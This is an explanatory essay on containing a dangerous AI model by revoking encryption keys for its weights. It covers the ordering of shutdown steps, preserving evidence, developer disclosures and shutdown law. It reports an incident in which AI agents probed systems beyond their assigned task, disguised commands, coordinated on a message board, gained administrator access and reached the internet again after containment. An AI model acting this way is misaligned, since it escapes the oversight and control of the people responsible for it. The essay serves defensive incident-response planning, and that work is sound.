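The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the model, which is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined users can still find a copy that someone has saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also can't make users install a safer version.

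Stolen weights pose similar risks, and Bengio and colleagues note that thieves, unlike legitimate developers, face no reputational or commercial pressure to use a model safely. The company could still ask cloud providers to look for customers running the stolen model, since one copy of the example model needs at least 25 large GPUs. It could also warn the people and organisations that the model is most likely to harm.

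### The order of actions

The order matters because a program automatically replaces failed servers. Suppose again that stopping the 100 servers takes 5 minutes, starting replacements takes another 4, and loading the weights takes about 3. The model's state after 15 minutes would then depend on what the security officer did and in what order.

| What the officer does | State of the model after 15 minutes |
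|---|---|
| Disables the key and stops nothing | All 100 servers are still running it |
| Stops the servers and leaves the key enabled | Replacement servers have been running it since minute 12 |
| Stops the servers, then disables the key at minute 10 | Replacement servers are running it, because they unwrapped the data keys at minute 9 |
| Disables the key, then stops the servers a minute later | It has not been running since minute 6 |

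The officer could instead switch off the replacement program. But a training job might also reload its last checkpoint after a crash, and an engineer's test script might start the model every night. Each would need its own off switch, whereas they all need the same root key if they load encrypted files.

For the example deployment, a full response could go as follows:

1. At minute 0, the officer uses the security account to disable the root key in every region and remove the servers' permission to use it.
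2. At the same time, a colleague blocks the servers' outgoing connections and stops the programs that carry out the model's commands.
3. At minute 1, the officer orders the provider to terminate all 100 servers. Restarting them is not enough, because each has a decrypted copy on its local drives.
4. At about minute 6, the team lists everything still running in the company's accounts and tries to load the checkpoint on a spare server. The attempt should fail.
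5. Over the next few hours, the team replaces passwords and signing keys, removes accounts and programs that the model created, and checks the key service's log for unusual requests before the revocation.
6. Over the next few days, it searches for other checkpoints and for models derived from this one. If anyone may have saved data keys, it encrypts the files again with new ones.

If someone may be copying the weights, the company should block the network before anything else. If the model may have permissions over keys, the officer has to remove those permissions before step 1, or the model could undo that step.

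No step in this list schedules the root key for deletion, because deletion would not lock the files any faster and would start a countdown while the company was still working out what had happened.

### Preserving evidence

Investigators may need to run the model after the company has locked it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour. In July, Wijk and colleagues could not query the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

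They worked instead from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because sandboxes had reset. About 7% contained commands that agents had disguised as different ones, although only in small trials that were easy to spot. A working copy of the model would have let the investigators test their explanations, for example by giving it an impossible task and no message board.

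If the company disables the key, it can later re-enable it briefly and let one isolated server load the model under supervision. Destroying the key rules this out, and a short waiting period could expire before an investigation is finished. If OpenAI had ordered a deletion on 23 July with AWS's minimum waiting period of 7 days, the key could have been gone by 31 July, before the METR team returned for its second visit on 5 August and its third on 15 August.

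Earlier checkpoints are also evidence. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Comparing checkpoints from different stages might show when the behaviour began and what encouraged it.

Stopping the servers destroys evidence, including the contents of their memory. The company could keep one server paused and disconnected from the network, but it would contain readable weights, so it would need guarding like any other copy. Continuously sending logs to a separate account is safer, because the logs remain available after the servers are stopped.

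The argument for destruction is that a locked model remains a target for thieves and for insiders who want it back. That risk is easier to accept for a few months of investigation than indefinitely. Joint custody of the key could reduce the risk during the investigation.

### What developers have disclosed

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its response had included encrypting the model: "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". According to its technical report, the company also moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and "began rekeying them". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promised tighter control over access to model weights in general.

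These statements omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the lock. OpenAI does not say in the technical report who holds the keys, whether they are in a cloud provider's key service or OpenAI's own HSMs, or who can make them usable again. It also does not explain what protected the weights before the incident.

"Rekeying" is also ambiguous. It could mean encrypting every checkpoint again with new data keys, or only rewrapping the old data keys, which would leave any saved copies of those keys usable.

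OpenAI's account covers one family of models at one developer, so it doesn't show what is normal in the industry. Anthropic has described a design that releases keys only to approved software, but said at the time that it was still researching and building it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

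### Shutdown duties in law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models show, before training began, that they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Even that definition applied to running models. A developer that could switch off all its servers would arguably have complied, even if anyone with access could have reloaded the files the next day. The duty also did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

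California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report serious safety incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure, but this concerns systems in use. Neither law, as enacted, specifically requires developers to be able to lock stored weights. A rule that did would also need to require a list of every checkpoint, so that a regulator could tell whether the lock covered them all.

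### A cheap barrier or false confidence?

The case for preparing to revoke keys is that it takes little effort and can prevent a bad situation from starting again. The large cloud providers already offer most of the tools. A reversible lock also makes it easier to act on weak evidence. If one false alarm a month took the model out of service for an hour, the company would lose 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of the model's running time. The on-call team at OpenAI might have judged the alert of 27 June differently if pausing had been routine, although OpenAI does not say that concern about disruption influenced the decision.

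The argument against relying on key revocation is that people may assume a model is contained once its key has been revoked. OpenAI's first attempt at containment shows how this can happen. On 5 July, after finding that intruders had administrator access to Artifactory, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The repair had worked as designed, but the people leading the response did not yet know about the message board or understand how the agents were working together.

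A disabled root key could mislead a company in the same way. The console would correctly show the key as disabled while 100 servers kept running the model. Managers might also spend less on monitoring or network limits because they had the lock, though those measures would have mattered most in July.

Regular drills would expose some of this. A drill should begin with an ambiguous alert early on a Sunday morning, and end only when the last running copy has stopped and a test server has failed to load the checkpoint. A drill that began when the officer disabled the key would mostly measure the cloud provider's speed.
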